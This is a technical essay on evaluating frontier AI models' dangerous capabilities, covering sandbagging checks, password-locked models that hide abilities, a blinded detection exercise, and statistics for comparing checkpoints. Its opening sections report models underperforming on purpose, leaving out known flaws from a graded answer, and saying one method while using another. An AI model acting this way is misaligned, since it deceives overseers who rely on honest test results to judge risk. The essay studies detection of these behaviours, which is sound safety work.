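Anthropic checked transcripts from Opus 4.6's required tests for sandbagging, much as it later did for Mythos 5. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from the final snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained ones. For tests it had run on the helpful-only version, it sampled only that version's transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts, and a researcher reviewed its responses wherever it gave a sandbagging score above zero or a general concern score of at least 3 out of 10.

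Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. This result depends on the grader, because no researcher read the transcripts that the grader marked as clean. In a separate Anthropic experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's work. Although that experiment concerned unsafe actions rather than sandbagging, it is a reason to use a grader from another company as well.

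Anthropic also looked for scores that fell during training, since a tendency to sandbag that developed partway through might show up as a drop. About 200 tasks had at least five trials on each of two or more snapshots. Anthropic flagged a task if the 30th percentile of an earlier snapshot's scores was above the 70th percentile of a later one's, so that small fluctuations wouldn't count. This left eight tasks:

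| Tasks with a clear drop | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Scores were near the maximum, and the tasks were prone to exploits that earn points without doing the work |
| Three on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | Later safety-trained snapshots refused more; the helpful-only version scored highly |
| One on cybersecurity | A quirk of the model's behaviour in shorter contexts |
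| Two more on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | No clear explanation; probably harmless variation in behaviour |

In the last two cases, refusals were very rare, and Anthropic made only a cursory investigation. It judged that the drops weren't concerning in light of its other evidence. That may well be right, since there were only eight drops in about 200 tasks and most have ordinary causes. But sandbagging that developed during training would look like these two drops, so they deserved a closer investigation than the other six.

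The check for drops can't detect sandbagging that began before the earliest snapshot. It also can't detect the case in the example above, where capability and holding back grow together, because the score stays at 0.30 and never drops. Anthropic acknowledged that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could go undetected if the model never wrote about it. It thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating their intention, but expected this to become a larger concern with more capable models.

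Anthropic repeated the transcript check on Opus 5 with 850 transcripts. Of these, 500 came from automated CB-1 tests of a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from cyber tests of the final model, and 150 from AI research tests of a near-final one. The grader scored 18 of the 850 above 1 out of 10 for possible sandbagging or general strangeness.

In 16 of the 18, the model found a way to score more points in a cyber or AI research test but didn't use it, on the grounds that this would be gaming the test. This was literally deliberate underperformance, but it probably made the scores more accurate, because exploiting a scoring loophole isn't the skill the tests are meant to measure. The other two came from tests of designing DNA that would pass safety screening. In one, the model noticed limitations in its answer but didn't mention them, and in the other, it said it would use one method and used another.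 Anthropic generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

The sample left out the tests needed to check the most important conclusion about Opus 5, that it fell short of CB-2. None of the 850 transcripts came from the novel biological design tests or the protein-design runs.

Anthropic also has direct evidence that a transcript can leave out relevant reasoning. It used a method that translates a model's activations into short descriptions, mostly on an early snapshot of Opus 5. In an expense-auditing task whose prompt didn't mention grading, the model noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice and wrote that it would point this out. At the same moment, the descriptions referred to a grader who probably wouldn't care, and the final answer included the double count without comment. A grader that reads only the text would have no access to the reasoning in those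 descriptions. The model's behavior was carelessness more than sandbagging, and Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Methods for detecting sandbagging are hard to test on commercial models, because nobody knows for certain whether those models are sandbagging. Researchers therefore build models with a known hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding version, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

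Fine-tuning on good answers recovered most of the hidden performance. A single demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote the answers, the locked model did better than the weaker one but often stayed far below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. If a developer trains B on answers from a much less capable A, B's score may understate its ability for the same reason. Greenblatt and colleagues raised this concern about Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

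The team tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding the model for correct answers. This often recovered most of the coding ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that training rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

These password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that learned to hold back by itself. The team added the lock at the end of training, and in a small artificial task, models that learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A model that learned to hold back by itself might also do so in response to more complicated features of its situation than a password.

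### A blinded detection exercise

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, later tested whether people could find such models. One team prepared five models. Three were honest, and two underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other team had to say which were which.

In the first phase, the testers could read transcripts, vary the prompts and probe activations, but couldn't train the models. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging. One of those three was a copy of their small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. They gave it a 95% chance of sandbagging, partly because they expected it to be more capable.

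In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer exposed the sandbagger they had missed before. They ran out of time to try this with the hacking test, the only test on which the other sandbagger held back, and changed their correct verdict on that model to a wrong one.

When the researchers later ran the missing experiment, one demonstration raised the second sandbagger's hacking score by about 35 points. Training on the test task had therefore recovered the hidden performance of both models. But the password had raised the same score by only 13 points, so most of the gain came from something other than the ability the model had been hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case on GPQA, the science test, so a large gain doesn't prove sandbagging.

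Training on other tasks was less reliable. It improved the model that held back on many tests, but didn't raise the hacking score of the model that held back only on hacking. Training the models to stop refusing didn't raise either sandbagger's scores, and most fell. Some earlier studies had more success with this, often using data closer to the test. A developer therefore can't assume that a helpful-only version is free of sandbagging just because it no longer refuses.

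The exercise can't give a general detection rate because it involved only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of testers. Both sandbagging models in the main round came from the same Llama model, and their makers had trained them specifically to fool testers. A commercial model that reasons openly about holding back might be much easier to catch.

For an upper bound, recovering the ability is more useful than explaining why it was missing. If one demonstration raises checkpoint A's score from 0.30 to 0.45, the developer should check that the gain carries over to new questions and, if it does, start from 0.45 whether A was sandbagging or had misunderstood the task. The gain may not carry over if the model is only copying the demonstration. In the detection exercise, for example, most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration because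 the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

When a later checkpoint scores lower than an earlier one, as in Anthropic's two unexplained cases, a developer that has both can use the earlier checkpoint's successful answers as the demonstrations and its score as the level to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered almost full performance from a password-locked model when the demonstrations came from the strong model it imitated when given the password.

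Answers from earlier checkpoints don't help if the later checkpoint has gained an ability that none of them had. The developer then needs another source of good answers, and there may be nobody who can write them for a three-day biology project. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for such tasks, if people can reliably judge the results.

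## How much do scores vary when the model has not changed?

A model that does its best can still score below its ability, through bad luck or because of how the test was run. In September 2026, Anthropic reported new scores on its virology exam for two unchanged models, after updating the test software to support the settings that control how hard newer models think. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

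Anthropic judged that the new software was equivalent to the old and that the changes did not reflect meaningful differences in CB-1 capability. This is reasonable for the decision at hand, because both models scored more than twice the human expert average under either version, and Anthropic already treats both as having reached CB-1. But the difference between the models changed by 0.07, which is almost the whole margin in the worked example. If they had been checkpoints A and B of one model, the developer could have reported either a gain or a loss, depending on which software it used.

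The change could come from random error, since a model rarely gives exactly the same answers twice. It could also come from the new settings suiting Mythos 5 better than Opus 5, which would change each model's elicitation gap. Averaging many runs would remove the random error but not the effect of the settings. Anthropic could tell the two apart by running both versions of the software several times on each model.

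### The standard error of a score

In 2024, published test scores seldom came with any estimate of their uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought in standard methods from other sciences. He treated the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole set. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

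√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 40% to 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

In the worked example, the developer allowed 0.05 for bad luck on a score of 0.30. If that test had 100 questions, the standard error would be about 0.046, and bad luck would lower the score by more than 0.05 about one time in seven. To reduce the risk to one in twenty, the developer would have to allow about 0.075. The margin for growth would then shrink from just under 0.08 to just under 0.055.

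The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about the same passage or procedure, and a model that misunderstands it may get them all wrong. Miller's correction for this tripled the standard error of one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, on results from Anthropic's models. That test was as informative as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. A weapons-related test with ten questions on each of ten laboratory methods could have the same problem.

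### Repeated attempts and new questions

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same question can give a different answer. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance of the score = (V + W)/n

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and W measures how much its answers to a single question vary, on average. If the developer averages K attempts at each question, W shrinks to W/K, but V stays the same because repeating a question doesn't change how hard it is.

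Miller works through a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. V is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, so even unlimited attempts can remove only two-thirds of the variance. On a test of this kind, the standard error would be:

| Questions | Attempts at each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
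| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Ten attempts at each of 100 questions measure the model's performance on those questions quite precisely, but they don't show whether the questions happened to be unusually easy or hard. A developer that treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 1.6 points when the correct figure was 3.2.

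Repeating an evaluation is more useful when comparing two models on the same questions, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness of the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions in such comparisons.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, to remove the randomness, because this can change the score itself. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly across questions from one-third to 1. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, and its expected score rises to 75% although its weights are the same. The differences between questions also grow, since the model now gets each one either always right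 or always wrong.

### Identical runs of long tasks

Small differences between runs can grow over a long task. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) may try different fixes first in different runs, and its later steps depend on that choice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified. According to a summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

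Other projects have repeated runs on different kinds of tasks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can make programs run faster, *AgentLens* (2026) reviews how coding agents work through a set of scenarios, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer.

| Source | Repeated runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Three models, each with two kinds of agent software, 60,000 attempts in all | Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points |
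| *Accelerate Bench* | Eight agents, three runs of every task | Standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points |
| *AgentLens* | One mid-range model, five runs | Standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index |
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra, five runs of 50 tasks | The same partial credit in every run on 48 tasks |

The variation comes mainly from borderline tasks. In *AgentLens*, the model passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. GPT-6 Astra had very few borderline tasks in *cua-speedrun*, so its scores hardly varied. A developer therefore can't use a noise estimate from another model, or even from a much earlier checkpoint. A model that is just starting to manage a dangerous task is likely to have many borderline attempts.

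Astra earned full credit on about 87% of attempts. Its results were steady, but with only 50 tasks, the choice of tasks still leaves a standard error of almost 5 points.

In *Accelerate Bench*, the first, second and last places never changed, but agents with similar scores swapped places between rounds. One agent scored 19.3%, 19.9% and 14.2% in its three rounds. Two checkpoints of the same model will often score as close together as the agents that swapped, so a single run of each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

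Bjarnason and colleagues also found that scores still varied at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this to the computing infrastructure, which doesn't behave identically each time.

### Graders and prompts

The choice of grader can change a score even when the model's work is the same. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent tells the user that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that read only the conversation would record a success, while one that checked the database might record a failure.

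Some graders make the same mistake every time. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring in its DNA-screening test may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't work. Repeating the test would give a more precise score without correcting either error.

Comparisons are especially difficult when the grader changes along with the model. In the ExploitGym benchmark, models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and a judge model checks whether each successful attack used the intended flaw. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, it used the model under test as its own judge. Two checkpoints tested this way could produce identical attacks and get different scores because one is a stricter judge. Using the same judge for both would avoid this.

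Prompting a model to continue can also change its score. ExploitBench measures progress towards attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, by counting how many of 16 markers a model captures. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 markers without extra prompting and 10.14 when the software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early. That increase of 0.52 is most of the 0.66 gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which averaged 10.80 with the same prompting. If a developer tested checkpoint A without the prompt and checkpoint B with it, much of the apparent improvement could come from the prompt.

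### Computing conditions and budgets

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows how much the computing resources available during a test can affect the score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. It kept the tasks and agent software the same and tried six resource configurations, from a strict limit at the recommended level to no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

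Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources reduced the number of tasks that crashed, but the score stayed within the noise because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, the model began to solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of software packages. Under a tight limit, they run out of memory during the installation, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

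The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences below 3 points on such coding benchmarks unless the testing conditions are documented and matched. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but hadn't measured this formally.

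Limits on time and tokens can have a similar effect. For ExploitBench, Anthropic raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that models using more effort wouldn't run out of time before using all their turns. Under the shorter limit, a later checkpoint that reasons for longer could score lower than an earlier one even if it were more capable. Stopping early can also lower a score. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 at diagnosing past engineering problems, and Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 might have ended its investigations sooner on the same token budget.

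To compare two checkpoints, the developer needs to match all these conditions. To get an upper bound, it should also set them generously, since a well-funded attacker can rent more memory and wait another day.

### The intervals on Anthropic's capability index

Combining many tests into one number reduces some of the noise, but a lot can remain. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. The scale fixes Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, at 130. Anthropic published these values, with 95% intervals, for the two models that swapped places on the virology exam:

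| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46) |

Opus 5 is ahead both times, by about 1 point, but the intervals are 8 to 10 points wide. Anthropic called the July values "statistically indistinguishable". Both models' scores then fell by more than that gap, with no change to their weights, because Anthropic updates its benchmarks and recalculates the whole index each time. If a developer used an index like this to decide when to repeat its dangerous-capability tests, an apparent change of 1 or 2 points would mean very little.

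The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculates the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Any two of the selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with entirely new ones. For a simple average, this method gives an interval about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. The index is more complicated than an average, so the size of the error could be different, but its intervals are still likely to be too narrow.

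For an upper bound, the top of the interval matters more than the central estimate. In September, the interval for Opus 5 extended 6.4 points above the estimate and 3.4 points below it.

### The highest of several checkpoints

When Anthropic counted the highest score from any snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6, it was also selecting for luck. Suppose five equally capable checkpoints take a test, and their scores have independent random errors. The highest of the five scores will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average. If every checkpoint would get 50% in the long run and the standard error is 5 points, the expected highest score is about 56%.

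This bias makes an upper bound more cautious. The developer compares an inflated score with the threshold, so it is more likely to add unnecessary safeguards than to omit necessary ones. The highest score is too low only if all five scores are below the true level, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening if the errors are independent.

In practice, the errors won't be fully independent, because the checkpoints usually answer the same questions. If those questions are unusually hard for the model, all five scores will be low, including the highest, so the developer still needs to allow for the choice of questions.

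The highest score is much less suitable for measuring trends. Its bias grows with the number of checkpoints, from about 0.56 standard errors with two to 1.54 with ten. With a standard error of 5 points, if a developer tests two checkpoints of one model and ten of its equally capable successor, the successor will appear almost 5 points better on average. The bias can also produce an apparent decline. If the developer compares the highest of five earlier checkpoints with a single score from the final one, the final checkpoint will look about 6 points worse on average, even if capability hasn't changed. Someone could mistake this for forgetting or sandbagging.

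Testing each checkpoint more reduces the upward bias from picking the highest-scoring checkpoint, because each score then has less random error. Anthropic ran its agent tests several times on each Opus 4.6 snapshot. A developer can also choose the best checkpoint with one set of questions and score it with a fresh set, so the selection does not bias the second score upward.

However, a hacker who can try a single task ten times and see which attempt worked does benefit from the best attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in several attempts, as an optimistic estimate of what it can do. For GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun*, five attempts raised the share only from 87.2% to 88.0%, but a model that succeeds inconsistently on more tasks would gain more.

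### Variation between neighbouring checkpoints

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores fluctuate near the end of pretraining, where neighbouring checkpoints should be almost equally capable. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights, scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points. Nishida and colleagues found much larger swings on multiple-choice tests, so a developer has to measure the variation on each test it uses.

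Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with a billion weights each. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of their training data. The tests whose scores varied most between these models also tended to vary most between the last checkpoints of a single run. This is useful because a frontier developer can't afford to train a model ten times to measure how much its scores vary by chance, but it can test ten checkpoints it has already saved.

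A test with many questions can still be noisy in this way. Heineman and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions whose scores have a small standard error by the usual formula but vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next. The formula treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out variation caused by the latest training steps.

One way to reduce the noise is to score the probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong. On MBPP, a coding benchmark, this raised the ratio of signal to noise from 2.0 to 41.8. The signal is how widely scores differ between models, and the noise is how much they vary across one model's last checkpoints. The method needs a known correct answer, so it would work for an exam but not for a three-day biology project with many possible good plans.

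Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints is more widely applicable. In Wang's example, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors. However, averaging treats all five checkpoints as the same model, so it would hide a sudden gain between the first and the fifth.

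Wang also points out that the variation between checkpoints leaves out any error from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. Thirty checkpoints could score within 2 points of one another and all be 5 points too low because the test happened to cover the topics the model knew least about. A new set of questions could reveal this error, but more checkpoints wouldn't.

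## How can a developer show that a later checkpoint is no more capable?

Finding no statistically significant difference between the scores of checkpoints A and B doesn't show that B is no more capable than A. A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the two were equal. As *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reminds biologists, such a test can provide evidence against that assumption but never for it. A small, noisy test will usually find no significant difference even when a real one exists, so a developer could get the result it wants by testing less.

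Medical researchers have often made the mistake of claiming that two treatments are equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence, 59 of which made this mistake.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The test has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed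 it in 6 of 10 attempts.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. But the success rate doubled, and ten runs per checkpoint are too few to rule out a real increase. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual confidence intervals on small tests. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two checkpoints gives a 90% interval for the change in success rate that runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 57, so these runs alone don't establish whether capability grew.

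Results on AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, add some evidence that capability grew between the checkpoints. The early checkpoint never completed the network, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports 0 of 10 for every other model. If the early checkpoint also had ten attempts, combining the results from both networks gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07.

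Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. The early checkpoint scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend, while the newer checkpoint was about seven months ahead. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint overlap, and the index isn't fully independent evidence because it includes AISI's networks. Real growth is still the more likely explanation.

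According to Epoch AI, the early version was an internal checkpoint, and Anthropic's partners received the newer, stronger one on April 7. AISI's first published results therefore probably understated the capabilities of the model those partners already had.

Before attributing a change in scores to the model, the developer has to check that the test stayed the same. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in both rounds, but its two reports don't state whether the agent software and the simulated network were also the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the filter that picks the final answer out of a model's text raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 0.232 to 0.566.

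### Putting a limit on the increase

Medicine has a standard solution, the non-inferiority trial. Suppose a new treatment is cheaper than the established one, and doctors would accept it if it were at most slightly less effective. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that researchers first fix the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness between the treatments. The new treatment passes if even the least favourable end of the interval is within the margin.

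For checkpoints, the unacceptable outcome is an increase in dangerous capability. If d is the measured increase from A to B and SE is its standard error, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

U = d + 1.645 × SE

The developer can claim that B is not meaningfully more capable on this test if U is below the margin M. A small test has a large standard error, which raises U, so testing less makes the claim harder to support. If U is above M, the developer has failed to rule out an increase that would matter, but hasn't shown that B is more capable.

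The developer should fix M before seeing B's scores, because afterwards it could pick a number slightly above U. In the worked example, the margin was just under 0.055 once the allowance for luck was large enough, so M could be 5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from its own data, and cautions that they show only which effect sizes the data exclude, not that the remaining effects are small enough to ignore.

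Published claims about language models rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a model compressed by storing it at lower precision was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

### A paired example

Suppose a developer gives the same 200 questions to both checkpoints. A answers 60 correctly and B answers 64, a rise of 2 percentage points. B solves 16 questions that A failed and fails 12 that A solved. A two-sided test on these 28 changed answers gives a p-value of about 0.57, which is far from significant.

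To find the upper limit, let s be the share of questions newly solved, f the share newly failed and n the number of questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, which gives

SE = √((s + f − (s − f)²)/n)

Here s is 0.08 and f is 0.06, so the standard error is 2.6 points and the upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 2.6, or about 6.3 points. This exceeds the 5-point margin, so B fails even though the difference is not significant.

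If the developer had kept only the two total scores, it would have had to treat them as independent, and the upper limit would have been almost 10 points. Pairing removes much of the uncertainty because questions that both checkpoints solve, or both fail, add nothing to the difference. Kübler and colleagues give a typical case in which each model scores about 50% and their results differ on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing in that case would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

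More questions help in either case. The table keeps the same proportions and changes only the size of the test.

| Questions | Newly solved | Newly failed | Two-sided p-value | Upper limit on the increase | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 12 | 0.57 | 6.3 points | Fails |
| 800 | 64 | 48 | 0.16 | 4.2 points | Passes |
| 3,200 | 256 | 192 | 0.003 | 3.1 points | Passes |

In the last row, B is almost certainly better than A, but it passes because the developer decided beforehand that an increase of this size wouldn't change its safety conclusion. A developer that looks only at p-values is most likely to be misled by the first row, which has the least evidence of a difference but the highest upper limit.

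Singh gives a formula for planning the number of questions. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about

n = (2.49/M)² × (s + f)

questions if the true increase is zero. With answers changing on 14% of questions and a 5-point margin, that is about 350. If B really has improved by 2 points, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the number rises to about 960. The developer can estimate s + f in advance by running A twice, since answers flip even when the model hasn't changed, and then adding something for the effect of training.

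Kübler and colleagues also recommend leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip, because they cost money and add no information about the difference. This is sensible for very easy questions but risky for questions that no checkpoint has yet solved, since a new dangerous ability may show up there first. A developer that drops questions also has to rescale the margin, because 4 more correct answers is an increase of 2 percentage points on a 200-question test but 4 on a 100-question one.

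A total score can hide a gain on one critical step, so a developer may also want to examine questions individually. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared small Qwen3 models question by question before and after training them to judge which questions they could answer. Each checkpoint attempted each question 32 times, and the paper found significant changes in only 32 of 4,848 comparisons. It warns that the rest may still have changed by amounts too small to detect.

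Those amounts could matter for a dangerous task. If A succeeds in 0 of 32 attempts at a step and B succeeds in 5, Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.053. The difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level, but B has completed a step that A never did. Corrections for making thousands of comparisons, like the one used in the Qwen3 study, require even stronger evidence before a change counts as significant. This avoids false alarms but misses more real gains.

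### What zero successes can rule out

Dangerous-capability tests often produce no successes at all, and the usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, as if the result were certain. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, discuss the same problem in small medical trials where no patient has a bad reaction. After n independent attempts with no events, the exact upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is

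1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 successes in 10 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 26%, because a model with that success rate would still fail all ten runs about one time in twenty. The early Mythos checkpoint's failures on Cooling Tower were therefore compatible with a success rate not far below the 30% that AISI later measured.

If A and B both score 0 of 10, their equal scores are little evidence of equal capability, because A's true success rate could be zero and B's could be 26%. B would have to fail 59 times in a row to bring the upper limit on its rate below 5%, and 299 times to bring it below 1%. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) points out that, across different problems, a model may have a small chance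 of solving even the ones it has never solved. The upper bound on the share of problems it could ever solve therefore stays close to 100%.

Even a 5% success rate gives an attacker who can try 20 times a 64% chance of at least one success.

The reason for the failures matters too. AISI noted that the early checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of Cooling Tower, so its zero result was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

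### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

A developer that wants to apply A's result to B could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose tests near the threshold.** The tests should use the skills that separate a model below the threshold from one above it, and A should succeed at some tasks and fail at others. It helps to include a third model that is known to be stronger. If the test can't distinguish that model from A, it probably can't detect an improvement in B.

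2. **Fix the conditions and the margin.** Before testing B, the developer writes down the questions, prompts, tools, graders, budgets, number of attempts and margin for each test. If several questions concern the same laboratory procedure, it also needs a method that accounts for the grouping. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test of this kind for prediction models.

3. **Run both checkpoints.** The developer should run A again alongside B, mixing their runs together, instead of reusing A's score from week 1. If A is a helpful-only version, B needs one as well, or the comparison should use harmless tasks that neither version refuses.

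4. **Check each domain separately.** B has to pass in biology, in cybersecurity and in any other domain where the developer wants to carry a result over. The developer doesn't need a stricter confidence level for this, because a wrong overall pass requires B to pass wrongly in at least one domain where its increase is too large. But B is less likely to pass everywhere by luck or merit. With an 80% chance in each of three independent domains, the chance of passing all three is only 51%.

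5. **Rerun the full evaluation if the limit exceeds the margin.** The developer shouldn't keep adding questions until B passes, since repeated checks give luck more chances to produce a pass. If it wants the option of a second batch of questions, it should plan for this in advance and use a stricter limit.

For the next update, the developer should compare the new checkpoint with A again, since small increases in capability add up. Axelsson notes that in medicine, the same drift across successive non-inferiority trials is called "biocreep".

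Careless testing also makes a pass easier. Sloppy work usually makes the treatments in a trial look alike, which hurts researchers who are looking for a difference but helps those who want to show non-inferiority. Axelsson therefore recommends safeguards to ensure that people deliver each treatment properly. The equivalent for checkpoints is a serious attempt to bring out the full ability of both. If poor prompts hold A and B to 30%, B will pass even if good prompts would have raised A to 40% and B to 60%.

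### Saturated tests

If the earlier checkpoint already scores 98% on a test, the later one can score at most 2 points higher, so it would stay within a 5-point margin however much it had improved. The main risk is that a developer keeps using a familiar test after its models have started scoring near the maximum.

AISI's smaller cyber tasks have nearly reached this point. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all six of its longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six. AISI had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate how long a task the models could handle.

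Restricting the token budget can make a saturated test useful again, but the comparison then applies only to that budget. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens. A and B might both score 50% with 2.5 million tokens, but B might score far higher than A with 100 million. The developer can check for such a gap by running a few tasks at the larger budget. Harder tasks are better, if they still measure the dangerous skill.

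### Expensive trials and cheap substitutes

Passing a margin is much harder in trials with people. A participant who has planned a biology project with A can't start the same project fresh with B, so each checkpoint usually needs its own group and the developer loses the benefit of pairing. If 30% of participants succeed with either checkpoint, the developer needs about 1,040 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing a 5-point margin. Anthropic's biology trial of Claude Opus 4.6 had twenty people in total. Even a 20-point margin would need about 65 in each group, and few developers could justify a margin that wide.

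Long automated tests have a similar problem. With the same 30% success rate, ruling out a 10-point increase on a test like The Last Ones would take about 260 runs of each checkpoint, and each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Scoring runs by the number of steps completed could considerably reduce the number of runs needed, because these scores vary less between runs than complete success or failure does.

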